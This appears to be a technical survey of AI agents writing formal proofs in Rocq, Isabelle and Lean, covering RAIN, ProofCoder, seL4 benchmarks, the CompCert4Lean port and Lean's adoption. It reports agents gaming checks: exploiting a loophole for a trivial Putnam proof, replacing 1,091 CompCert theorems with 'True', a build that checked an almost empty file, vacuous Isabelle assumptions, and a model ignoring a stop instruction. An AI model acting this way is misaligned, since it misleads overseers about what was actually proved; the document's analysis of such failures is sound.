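One of the ten, Problem A3, also comes with a caveat. The problem is about a game in which a player who can't move loses. The Rocq statement allowed a strategy to make no move, and the agent used this loophole to get a trivial proof. When asked to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a strengthened statement before concluding that the encoding itself was flawed. The researchers then pointed it to a better formulation in Lean by the company Axiom, which the agent translated into Rocq and proved in about an hour.

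Lean helped with the other problems too, because a model had produced all 12 Rocq statements from Lean versions and the original English. The result shows that an agent can prove hard theorems in Rocq nearly as well as in Lean, but people working in Lean had already done part of the preparation.

### Two specialised agents for Rocq

In the CertiCoq project, the agent could edit files and run the compiler but couldn't see the proof state. Paraskevopoulou found its repairs slow and often circular, with one fix causing the next error. Two systems from late 2026 address this problem.

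*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the feedback in two ways. First, it reruns the file with a query just before the failing step and returns the goals and hypotheses at that point. Without these, if a `rewrite` step fails and Rocq reports only that it found no matching term, the message doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong hypothesis, applied it in the wrong direction, or made a mistake earlier. Second, RAIN temporarily skips the failed branch of the proof so that the model also receives errors from later branches. Several errors together may show that the whole plan is wrong, which a single error can't.

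RAIN proved 90.3% of a sample from CoqStoq, a collection of theorems from open-source Rocq projects. Rango, an earlier prover, proved 32.0% of a larger selection in 2025. General coding agents with no special Rocq feedback had success rates similar to RAIN's, so most of the improvement must come from stronger models and from letting them work as agents. RAIN's advantage was its lower cost. It was 49% cheaper than Claude Code running DeepSeek-v4-flash and 17% cheaper than Codex running GPT-5.4. Zhou and colleagues also tested RAIN on a project published after the models' release, and it still proved over 90%, which is better evidence against memorisation than differences in wording.

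Results are lower on proof obligations that come straight from C code. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) used 280 of these, including 80 from a verification of Linux kernel functions. In its best configuration, ProofCoder proved 60% of them at about half the cost of the previous best system, which proved 47%.

One of their examples shows how ProofCoder repairs a proof. A loop has checked every array element before position i, and the task is to show that the element at position j is valid, where j ≤ i. ProofCoder first applied the loop's invariant to j and failed, because the invariant only covers positions strictly before i. It then split the proof into the cases j < i and j = i, kept the part that worked, and found a separate hypothesis that covered the second case. The older system found the same split but didn't find that hypothesis, and used up its budget on unrelated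 rewriting.

The 60% may understate what ProofCoder can do. The other 200 obligations are, by one measure, the largest in a collection for which no reference proofs exist. Earlier systems had solved only 88 of them, and some of the rest may be false. Library lemmas are known to be provable, and often have similar lemmas nearby for the agent to imitate. A team verifying new code will face both kinds of task, so a 90% score on library lemmas probably overstates how well the agent would do on that team's code.

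### The seL4 kernel in Isabelle

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its correctness proof in Isabelle took roughly 20 person-years and has grown to about 200,000 lines. Published success rates on its theorems have risen quickly, but they come from different test sets:

| Test on seL4 | Model | Budget per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, 340 selected theorems | GPT-4 | not comparable | 27.06% |
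| Zhang and colleagues, 660 theorems from ten theories | fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 5 attempts | 37.12% |
| The same 660 theorems | the same model | 256 attempts | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues, nearly 3,000 theorems | none, Sledgehammer only | 2 hours | 40.3% |
| The same theorems | fine-tuned Mistral-7B with search and Sledgehammer | 2 hours | 77.6% |

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on about 200,000 proof steps with explanations. They present its 51.67% success rate as an improvement on Selene's 27.06%, but note that a direct comparison is difficult. The choice of theorems greatly affects success rates. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Selene's method with GPT-4o on their own test set, and it proved only 5.6% of the theorems.

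Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of each theorem had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, the model proved 54.3% with this help and 22.9% without it. In a real project, somebody would first have to work out which lemmas to supply. The successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps. In the theory linking the kernel's design to its C code, which matters greatly for assurance, the model proved 13 of 46 theorems.

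He and colleagues' system searches for a proof one step at a time:

1. A fine-tuned model suggests 128 possible next steps for a proof state.
2. Isabelle tries them. Fixed rules repair some of the rejected ones, for instance by replacing a lemma name that doesn't exist with a similar one that does.
3. Two counterexample finders discard states that can't be proved, and another tool discards duplicates.
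4. The search continues from the states that the model considers most promising.
5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to outside automatic provers, tries to finish the best of the remaining states.

The 77.6% is the share of theorems proved, and many of the theorems have very short proofs. (The paper's tally of failures suggests a figure nearer 76%.) The theorems the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The system proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

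About 60% of the errors in failed searches were references to facts that didn't exist where the model tried to use them. Zhao and colleagues saw the same weakness in Lean.

None of these tests gave a current frontier model the freedom of a modern agent, so the difference between 20% on long seL4 proofs and 100% on Iris isn't evidence that Isabelle is harder than Rocq. Opus 4.7 or a later model might do far better on seL4. He et al. name agents based on frontier models as a next step.

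### An agent in Isabelle

The closest thing to such a test in Isabelle concerns a small part of Isabelle itself. When Isabelle prints a formula, it leaves out type labels that a reader doesn't need. An algorithm is meant to remove as many labels as possible while leaving enough for Isabelle to recover the original types from the printed text. Nobody had stated precisely what the algorithm should guarantee, and one release printed some formulas without labels they needed.

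Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, gave the job to Claude Opus 4.6. It worked through Isabelle/Q, an interface that lets an agent edit files, inspect proof states, search for facts and call Sledgehammer. The agent formalised two written proofs, one by a human expert and one that another agent had drafted:

| Source of the written proof | Cost of the written proof | Isabelle lines | Cost of formalising it |
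|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | about five days of work | 1,938 | $139 |
| Agent | $70, plus a day of human review | 2,071 | $140 |

The team read what the agent had stated but didn't write any Isabelle code. In one version that Isabelle had accepted, the main theorems held only under abstract assumptions, and nothing connected them to the algorithm's actual output. In the other, which Isabelle had also accepted, the agent had made assumptions about a function before defining it. This could have allowed a proof of a contradiction, although the agent didn't exploit it.

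The proof is also limited to a simplified algorithm that leaves out the optimisations in Isabelle's real code. The printing bug was in one of those optimisations, and the team had to correct it separately.

### How much the interface contributes

These projects differ in model, tools and task. In September 2026, Viennot and colleagues varied only the tools. They started with an interface that could only compile a Rocq file. Claude Fable 5 then proposed one feature at a time, smaller models tried each new version on a fixed set of problems, and Fable kept the features that helped.

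The final interface keeps Rocq running, so that a model can try a step, see the resulting goals and go back. This cuts the time for a typical check from 266 milliseconds to about one. It also offers a command that tries a range of automatic tactics. Four models used it on 244 competition problems, with five minutes per attempt:

| miniF2F in Rocq, share proved in one attempt | Compiler only | Established Rocq tools | New tools |
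|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% |

With the new tools, Haiku did about as well as Sonnet, a much stronger model, did with only the compiler. Part of the gain doesn't depend on a model, since the automatic tactics alone solved 21% of the problems, more than Haiku did with only the compiler. Most surprisingly, lemma search didn't raise the models' success rate on the problems that Viennot and colleagues used to develop the tools, even though the models used it heavily. These problems were standalone exercises, and search probably matters more in a large project.

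The time limit also makes the tools look more valuable than they are. In an earlier run by Baudart and colleagues, Opus 4.6 proved 81% of the same 244 problems with only the compiler. The newer Opus 4.8 proved 43% here, presumably because it had only five minutes. With a strong model, better tools therefore seem to save time and money more than they extend what it can eventually prove.

The benefit was smaller on larger tasks. When building five small multi-file Rocq projects, Sonnet succeeded in 14 of 20 runs with the new tools and 10 of 20 with the compiler, a difference that could be due to chance.

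The team then copied the tools to Lean and tested Sonnet on 60 older Putnam problems. It solved 33% with the compiler, 33% with the copied tools and 42% with an established set of Lean tools. Only the 20 problems of medium difficulty could show much difference between the tools, because Sonnet solved nearly all of the 20 easy ones with the compiler alone and none of the 20 hard ones with any tools. The results therefore don't establish that Lean users gain less from good tools.

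Contamination also makes the result harder to interpret. Many Lean solutions to these problems are on GitHub, and Sonnet may have trained with the established Lean tools, as Mistral's Leanstral did. If so, the established tools' advantage over the copied ones comes partly from Sonnet's practice with them. Viennot and colleagues chose Rocq for their main experiment because they thought both risks were smaller there.

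### What tools replaced and what people supplied

Neither Rocq nor Isabelle lacks public text. What a model lacks in a project like seL4 is knowledge of the project's own definitions, lemmas and tactics. He and colleagues measured how far tools can make up for this by adding them one at a time to DeepSeek v3.2, a general model with no special training on seL4. They used a sample of 200 theorems:

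| Method | Proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| With step-by-step search | 12.5% |
| With retrieval of similar proof steps and relevant lemmas | 33.0% |
| With Sledgehammer as well | 52.0% |
| Small model trained on seL4, with search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Tools closed almost three quarters of the gap between the untrained general model and the full system. Some of that gain comes from Sledgehammer, which proves about 40% of seL4 theorems without a model. But retrieval alone added 20 points by showing the model project text that it hadn't learned. An agent that can read the repository gets the same benefit, which helps explain why RAIN did so well on a project newer than its models.

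This remedy works only when the model has an existing project to read and already knows the language reasonably well. It would help much less with a language such as PAT, where there is little to retrieve. For Rocq, Isabelle and Lean, differences in training data no longer seem to determine whether a strong agent can finish a typical library proof, but they may still affect how long it takes. No matched test has compared the three on long proofs about real systems.

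Human experts in each language supplied most of what the verifier can't check. Iris's developers had written the statements and arranged the lemmas. seL4's proof engineers had, in effect, chosen the lemmas that Zhang and colleagues gave their model. Paraskevopoulou had co-written the proof used as the template for CertiCoq, and Kappelmann's co-authors included long-standing Isabelle researchers. An assurance team that adopts one of these languages can now leave much of the proof writing to an agent, but it still needs someone who can read a theorem in that language and notice a missing bound.

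## A verified C compiler moved from Rocq to Lean

The Iris and seL4 developers chose their proof assistants years before language models could write proofs. A project in that position can now move to another language, as well as use agents that know its current one. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert, directing many agents in parallel, translated the core of a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One reason for the move was that agents are getting better at Lean proofs, so this is the most direct evidence so far that model skill can be a reason for a mature project to change languages. The paper also reports a test in which an agent did better work on the Lean version, though the test can't show that the language was the cause.

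### What CompCert proves

A program can be correct in C and still go wrong if the compiler turns it into faulty machine code. CompCert is a compiler for life-critical and mission-critical software, and its developers have proved in Rocq that it doesn't introduce such faults. Slightly simplified, the theorem is

compile(p) = OK(a) ⇒ every observable behaviour of a is one that p allows

where p is the C program and a is the assembly program. Observable behaviour includes what a program prints and whether it stops. C often allows more than one behaviour. In `f() + g()`, if `f` prints A and `g` prints B, the output may be AB or BA. The compiled program may print either of these, but never AA.

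The theorem does not cover programs that the compiler rejects, and it stops applying once a program does something that C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. It covers only the steps between parsing and assembling, so the parser, assembler and linker stay in the trusted base.

CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages. Each step has its own proof, and the proofs combine into the final theorem. The first verified version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The part that Wang and colleagues ported now has 149,038 lines.

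The team wanted the compiler in Lean so that other Lean projects could use its definitions of C and of computer memory alongside Mathlib. They also expected agents to find a Lean version easier to maintain and extend. That was partly a guess, since Kan and colleagues' agent had already proved every lemma in the core of Iris in Rocq, but beliefs about which language suits agents can influence a project's choice even if they are wrong.

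### Translating definitions before proofs

In *ITPEval*, GPT-5.5 translated only 5.2% of library files between proof languages in one attempt. The CompCert agents, by contrast, had thousands of attempts, feedback from Lean's compiler and a plan.

The plan's main purpose was to let many agents work at once without building on each other's mistakes. If one agent mistranslates the definition of memory, every proof that uses memory may have to be redone. So the agents first looked for design choices that could cause trouble later, and tested solutions to the riskiest ones. For example, CompCert uses an infinite list of events to describe a program that runs forever. Rocq has a built-in kind of data for such lists, but Lean doesn't. The agents represented the list as a function that takes a position and returns the event there, then checked that they could rebuild the proofs that depend on it.

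They then split the project into 166 units, 154 from the Rocq source and 12 shared between them. Agents translated the definitions and theorem statements but left most proofs for later. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq source. After repairs, the expert froze the definitions and statements, and only then let agents start on the proofs in bulk.

| Stage of the port, 2026 | Main dates | Share of recorded tokens |
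|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope and testing risky choices | 11–17 August | 10.9% |
| Translating definitions and statements | 17–20 August | 2.6% |
| Reviewing and repairing them | 20 August – 2 September | 58.6% |
| Writing proofs automatically | 2–21 September | 26.5% |
| Finishing proofs in guided sessions | 21–22 September | 0.9% |
| Building and testing the compiler | 22–24 September | 0.5% |

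Of the 4,908 proof obligations, mostly theorems, 170 were finished when this work began. The automatic stage completed another 4,267. For the remaining 471, the expert started separate sessions, usually one per file, and told the agents to keep going. The agents found the proofs themselves. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol until 17 September and on GPT-6 Astra after that.

Checking the translation used more than twice as many tokens as writing the proofs. Some of that checking was probably unnecessary, since the last error with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven broad review rounds, although nobody could have known at the time that it was the last.

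The expert sent 1,071 substantive messages, and 951 of them were about organising the work. Only three proposed a technical solution, and an agent corrected one of those. The other 117 asked technical questions or approved technical decisions, and someone who didn't understand compilers might have approved the wrong ones, so the small number of proposals doesn't show that the port needed little expertise. Comparing the six weeks with the years spent on CompCert would be unfair, because Wang and colleagues didn't record how many hours the expert worked, and because the agents started with a finished design and a complete set of proofs to imitate.

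### 1,091 statements reduced to "True"

The first review found that agents had replaced 1,091 statements with `True`. A simplified example shows how harmless this can look:

The Rocq source requires a proof that whenever a compiler pass successfully translates a source program, the resulting target program preserves the source program's behavior. In Lean, the corresponding theorem takes `translate p = some a` as a hypothesis and concludes `Preserves p a`.

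-- what an agent might leave in its place
theorem pass_correct : True := trivial
```

Lean accepts the second version, but its statement is just `True`, which holds by definition, so proving it shows nothing about the compiler pass. The theorem's name still suggests that someone has proved the pass correct, and a progress report based on the number of proved theorems would have counted it.

The same review found that the command meant to build the whole project had been building only one nearly empty file. None of the translated modules were connected to that file, so the successful builds up to that point had shown very little.

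Later rounds found subtler problems. In one case, an agent had translated a definition of list membership into a logically equivalent one that lacked the rules later proofs needed. The number of units with a critical problem or missing evidence peaked at 104 and fell to one in the last broad round. A recheck then closed that one.

Two errors surfaced only during the proof stage. One was in a function that converts numbers between formats. It turned 1.0 into a different value, which became 0 when converted to an integer. An agent trying to prove the function correct found that the theorem was false and proved its negation in Lean. Proof work can catch a mistranslation like this one because it makes a theorem impossible to prove, but one that weakens a theorem makes the proof easier, so the project depended on the reviews to catch those errors.

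In the last review round, which checked the list of proof obligations, 25 of the 166 units never got an accepted result. The expert waived the remaining checks after a limited repair and recheck.

### How closely the port matches the original

The Lean theorem is about the Lean compiler and the Lean definitions of C and assembly. No proof connects these to the Rocq versions, so Wang and colleagues rely on the source reviews and on tests that compare the two compilers.

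In the best of these tests, Wang and colleagues compiled 18,807 programs with optimisation turned on and compared the compilers' intermediate code after each of nine stages. The code was identical every time. This is much stronger evidence than finished programs printing the same output, because a badly translated optimisation may miss opportunities to improve the code without producing a wrong program. To check that the test could detect errors, the researchers deliberately introduced them into seven of the stages. The test caught each error at the right stage, though some showed up in only 27 of 180 programs.

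They also ran 202 functions from the specification on 37.4 million inputs and got bit-for-bit identical results from both versions. For basic floating-point arithmetic, these tests are the only evidence that the two versions match, because the port uses Lean's own model of floating-point numbers and no theorem relates it to CompCert's.

The tests can't check the definition of C. Suppose an agent had mistranslated one rule so that, in Lean, every write to an array counted as undefined behaviour. The compiler would produce the same code and pass every test, but the theorem would no longer guarantee anything about programs that write to arrays. Only a person or an agent reading the definition could notice the mistake. Anyone who wants to use the port for assurance should start by reading the definitions of C and assembly, which are a small part of its 391,963 lines.

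### What has to be trusted now

Moving to Lean also changed the trusted base. Lean's kernel and standard axioms replaced Rocq's kernel and the axioms that CompCert assumes. Wang and colleagues checked 75,348 declarations and found no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Running the compiler now requires trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, whereas CompCert relies on Rocq's translation to OCaml and on the OCaml compiler. The port also adds unverified code to pass programs between Lean and the parts of CompCert that remain in OCaml.

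In August 2026, while this work was under way, Lean's developers published two reports on kernel soundness bugs, which can let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that users can now recheck a project with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. If a proof passes both con-leche and a Rust version of it, a programming mistake in either is unlikely to have let a false proof through.

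Rechecking would make the CompCert4Lean theorem more trustworthy, but it wouldn't check the program that compiles the C code. According to de Moura, any bugs that could still affect con-leche are most likely in Lean's compiler and runtime. CompCert4Lean uses the same compiler and runtime every time it runs.

Any kernel would have accepted the 1,091 empty theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run such tests systematically on many of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October. CompCert4Lean is unusually well examined by that standard.

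### Whether the agent did better in Lean

Once the port worked, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours with each version of the compiler to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. On 29 small test programs, code from its best Lean compiler took 11.7% less time to run than code from the original CompCert, and code from its best Rocq compiler took 2.3% less.

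Both figures include any difference that existed before Astra started, and the Lean compiler had already been changed since its release. The paper also gives times for the starting compilers, over a larger set that combines the small programs with ten inputs from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite. From these it is possible to work out how much each agent improved on its own starting point:

| Reduction in running time | Small programs, from original CompCert: Rocq | Lean | All 39 workloads, from own starting point: Rocq | Lean |
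|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Lean stays ahead for all three models, but for DeepSeek and Kimi the lead is less than two points, which is within the measurement error. All three models started from the same Lean compiler, yet the code it generated was 1.8% faster than original CompCert's in Astra's measurements, 3.2% faster in DeepSeek's and 0.4% slower in Kimi's. Comparing each result with its own starting point removes only some of this error. On the SPEC inputs alone, Kimi's Rocq compiler did slightly better than its Lean one.

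Astra's lead is too large to dismiss in this way. In Lean it added path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling, all with correctness proofs, and changed 2,833 lines. In Rocq it changed 252 lines and added no new verified optimisation. Some of the gain came at a price, since the Lean compiler ended up about 19% slower at compiling than when Astra started, compared with 5% for the Rocq one. (Even before that, it took nearly twice as long as CompCert.)

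Wang and colleagues suggest that Astra did better because it could try more ideas. It produced 106 versions in Lean that built completely, including the proofs, and 40 in Rocq, using a similar number of tokens. But many of the 106 were variations on one idea and could reuse the same proofs. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with 48 successful versions in Lean and 76 in Rocq, although the researchers counted those differently.

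### Why the language may not be the cause

Each model had one run in each language. If the language made no difference, all three results would still favour Lean by chance one time in eight. All three models also started from the same compilers, so anything unusual about the Lean compiler would have affected all three results.

The Lean code was unusual because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had written it only weeks before, so Astra was working on code that it or a closely related model had organised. The Rocq code has been public for many years and models have probably trained on it, which may have helped with the Rocq version. Nobody knows how these two advantages compare.

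Another possibility is that Lean rebuilds the project faster, which would give an agent more tries in 24 hours without it being any better at Lean. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) reports that one test program with 100 function calls took 1.06 seconds to verify in the paper's Lean version of Iris, compared with 11.2 seconds in Rocq. CompCert's proofs don't use Iris, so this only shows that speed is worth measuring.

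Proof skill also probably doesn't explain any advantage that DeepSeek and Kimi had in Lean. Neither model added a new verified optimisation in either language. They mostly adjusted the rules for when to apply existing ones, such as when to copy a short function into the code that calls it, which needs little or no new proof. DeepSeek also ignored an instruction to stop if it found records of earlier optimisation work, so its runs may not have been independent searches.

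A better experiment would start with two compilers that produce equally fast code, and give each model perhaps ten runs on each compiler. Every run would use the same test inputs and the same limit on compilation time, and researchers would hold back some programs until the end. They could also record build times and set a second budget in builds instead of hours. To separate the effect of the language from that of the code's history, they could have agents rewrite the Rocq version from scratch too, using the same workflow. If Astra did just as well on the rewritten Rocq compiler, the advantage would come from the way agents organise code, not from Lean.

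It would also help to have every agent add the same optimisation, such as loop unrolling, and prove it correct. This would test proof skill much more directly than an open-ended search for speed improvements.

### Other ports and the way back

Projects also move to Lean for reasons unrelated to AI models. De Medeiros and colleagues give five such reasons for porting Iris from Rocq to Lean, including Mathlib, better tools for writing tactics and the hope of faster proofs. A large group of contributors worked on the port, Iris-Lean, for several years, mostly without agents, and it now covers nearly all of Iris's core.

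De Medeiros and colleagues have already used Mathlib to do something that earlier Iris projects could not. They extended Total Eris, a logic built on Iris for proving that programs with random choices work and eventually stop, to cover programs that draw random real numbers. The extension requires a good deal of measure theory. A team of agents first ported the existing logic to Lean within a few days, and the researchers then built the extension on the theory already in Mathlib. Some projects would therefore have a good reason to move to Lean even if agents turned out to be equally good at Rocq.

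Agents are also bringing ordinary software into Lean. By November 2026, Andrews and Zhang had used Claude Opus 5.5 to write 613,318 lines of Lean that copy parts of the standard Python interpreter (*Formalizing CPython*, 2026). They tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. The accepted functions cover 16% of the interpreter, and the work led to 418 bug reports.

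These projects all move code into Lean, but agents can also do large amounts of work in other proof systems. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes agents formalising a topology textbook in Isabelle, with no human-written code. One of the researchers had previously used ChatGPT 5.2 to produce, in roughly two weeks, about 130,000 lines on the same book in Megalodon, a much less common system. Neither project is a port, since the agents started from a textbook. IsarIris is an Isabelle version of Iris, but it is an incomplete prototype that assumes some of the results it needs.

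If one expert can move CompCert in six weeks, the years of work already put into Rocq or Isabelle are a much weaker reason to stay, so projects could converge on Lean faster than they otherwise would. The same methods should also make it easier to move from Lean to another proof assistant, so a team that regretted switching, or wanted a second version as a check, would no longer need years to port its work.

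Moving a project out of Lean may well be harder than moving one in, though. CompCert was a good candidate partly because most of its foundations were ported with it, including its floating-point library, which took more than 50,000 lines of Lean. Iris's new probability logic would be harder to move to Rocq, because it relies on parts of Mathlib that Rocq may not have. The more a project uses Mathlib, the more its developers would have to rebuild in the new language. That language would also have to be one that agents write well, which is true of Rocq and Isabelle but probably not of PAT.

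A port also has to be updated when the original changes. CompCert4Lean is a port of CompCert 3.17, and the program logics and verified kernels built on CompCert are still in Rocq. The Iris developers deal with this by labelling each Lean definition with the name of its Rocq counterpart, so that software can report when the two versions no longer match. Iris-Lean's simpler treatment of "for all" and "there exists" has also led an Iris maintainer to propose the same change for the Rocq version.

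## Whether tools and users are gathering around a few languages

When porting is easy, developers can change languages even late in a project. In mathematics, most people who work with AI have chosen Lean. People who use AI to verify software still work in several languages, although Lean seems to be becoming more common there too. Counts that combine the two fields make Lean look more dominant in assurance than it is.

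### Mathematics has gathered around Lean

AI companies now publish major mathematical results together with Lean proofs. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, and the model that found the ten arguments also formalised each one in Lean. On 8 September OpenAI resolved an old problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published both an ordinary proof and a Lean version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, observed that other recent AI results had also come with Lean proofs. In October OpenAI released more than 700 further manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs, according to Wang and colleagues, who ported CompCert.

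Anthropic also used Lean for its largest mathematical project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than six times as many lines as Mathlib had in October 2025. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to formalise the theorem in Lean since 2024, so Anthropic had good reason to choose Lean regardless of how well Claude handled other languages.

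The best-known specialised provers, which are models or agents that developers have built mainly to write proofs, all work in Lean too:

| Prover | Developer | Year | First built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek | 2025 | mathematics |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | a group led from Princeton | 2025 | mathematics |
| Seed-Prover | ByteDance | 2025 | mathematics |
| Aristotle | Harmonic | 2025 | mathematics |
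| Leanstral | Mistral AI | 2026 | work in Lean repositories |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | largely the Goedel-Prover group | 2026 | software |

The last row shows how investment in mathematics can spread to assurance. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites both Goedel papers, and the three papers have at least five authors in common. These researchers had learned to train Lean provers on mathematics, so staying with Lean was natural when they turned to software.

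Researchers have also trained specialised models for other languages, including Verus, Dafny and TLA+, and for the Isabelle proofs of seL4. Most of these came out of single research projects, whereas companies sell or maintain several of the Lean provers. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) gives 16 March 2026 as the first version's release date and 30 June as its retirement date. Its replacement came out two days later. Teams that work in Lean get upgrades like this without training a model themselves.

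### What a Lean prover can do for software

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a model that is licensed for anyone to use for free and has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it by reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model received a theorem, tried to prove or disprove it, and revised its answer after each set of errors. In the other, it worked in a code repository, editing files, running commands and retrieving the current goals from Lean.

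With eight attempts per problem and up to 4 million tokens per attempt, it solved 587 of 672 Putnam problems. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem. The company estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs at least $300 per problem at its highest setting, where that system solved seven fewer problems.

Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 mainly on mathematics but also used it to look for bugs in 57 Rust repositories. The tool Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean. Leanstral then inferred what the code was probably for, wrote properties that it should satisfy, and made four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it made four attempts to disprove the property.

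This process flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported. One bug was in an integer-decoding function that adds 1 to its input, so the largest 64-bit number makes it overflow. The other 36 properties didn't point to real bugs, presumably in many cases because Leanstral had misjudged what the code was meant to do. A Lean prover trained on mathematics can already help with software, but it still makes mistakes about fidelity.

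### Why Lean and not Isabelle

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* attributes Lean's position to the combination of being able to write new proof procedures in Lean itself, Mathlib's deep library, and tools that let other programs read the state of a proof. In their December 2025 paper on translating informal proofs, Wang and colleagues point to Lean's large corpus and to a community that helps AI researchers connect their models to Lean. Fashion may also play a part. In a February 2026 discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, David Michael Roberts doubted that an AI company would "pass up mentioning using Lean like the cool kids are".

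Corpus size doesn't explain why researchers prefer Lean to Isabelle, because Isabelle's archive is larger. Xu and colleagues, the designers of MiniLang, argued in 2025 that Isabelle was the best foundation for AI-written proofs about real software. Isabelle's proof style lets an author state the main intermediate facts and leave the details to strong automation, and its archive covers program verification and computer security as well as mathematics. Yet only 8 of the 58 recent papers in their survey used Isabelle.

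To find out why, they talked to leading members of the Isabelle community and to researchers who had moved from Isabelle to Lean. They heard two main complaints:

- Isabelle had no interface through which a training program could run many proof attempts at once and read the results.
- Models found Isar hard to write. Xu and colleagues cite a system in which 76% of failed attempts were syntax errors.

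Both problems now have at least partial solutions. Xu and colleagues built such an interface along with MiniLang, and *ITPEval* cut checking time by keeping Isabelle running between files. Claude has also formalised an algorithm in Isabelle using tools made for agents. But the researchers who left have since built datasets and tools for Lean, so fixing the problems that made them leave may not bring them back.

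In the same survey, Xu and colleagues sorted 46 papers on AI provers by subject. Of these, 30 dealt only with competition mathematics and 7 with other mathematics. The remaining 9 covered all of computer science, including program verification. (They call the survey brief and don't explain why this count covers 46 papers and the other covers 58.) A count of papers by language therefore mostly reflects which languages mathematicians and AI researchers use.

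### Software benchmarks are more evenly spread

Bursuc and colleagues listed the main benchmarks for Lean, Dafny and Verus in September 2025. The table below leaves out the mathematical ones and VerifyThisBench, which covers several verifiers.

| Language | Software benchmarks listed in September 2025 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | FVAPPS, VERINA, CLEVER, VeriBench | 5,178 |
| Dafny | DafnyBench | 782 |
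| Verus | Verified Cogen (also in other languages), Verus-Bench | 373 |

Lean's lead comes almost entirely from FVAPPS, which has 4,715 tasks with relatively weak specifications. Without it, Lean has 463 tasks, fewer than Dafny.

Since then, researchers have added large benchmarks in several languages. VeriContest has 1,007 problems in Verus, VeriSoftBench has 500 in Lean, and the full VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 from eight real Verus systems. These totals are a poor guide to Rocq or Isabelle, whose users mostly test models on existing projects.

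Benchmarks can also be a misleading sign of adoption. Researchers may build one for a language because models do badly in it or because nobody has tested them on it yet. The languages people choose for real verification projects are better evidence.

### Software projects in several languages

The largest of these projects used Rocq. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) identifies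 the prover as Rocq and explains the method.

OSS-Fuzz runs each library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs are about RISC-V machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They are also very long, and one binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

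For another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust, and the team used Verus to verify it. Anthropic thus published major work in Lean, Rocq and Verus within two months. Rocq may have been chosen partly because two authors, Jason Gross and Nickolai Zeldovich, had worked on verified software in it for years. Theorem also works in more than one language. Its *lf-lean* describes a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean. The translation took about two days of human effort, and the company estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 years.

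Other software teams have chosen Lean. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub system in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human involvement. The system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is a poor measure of how much of the code they cover, because the agents choose what to state. Andrews and Zhang also chose Lean for their formal copy of the Python interpreter, which has 18,898 theorems and lemmas so far.

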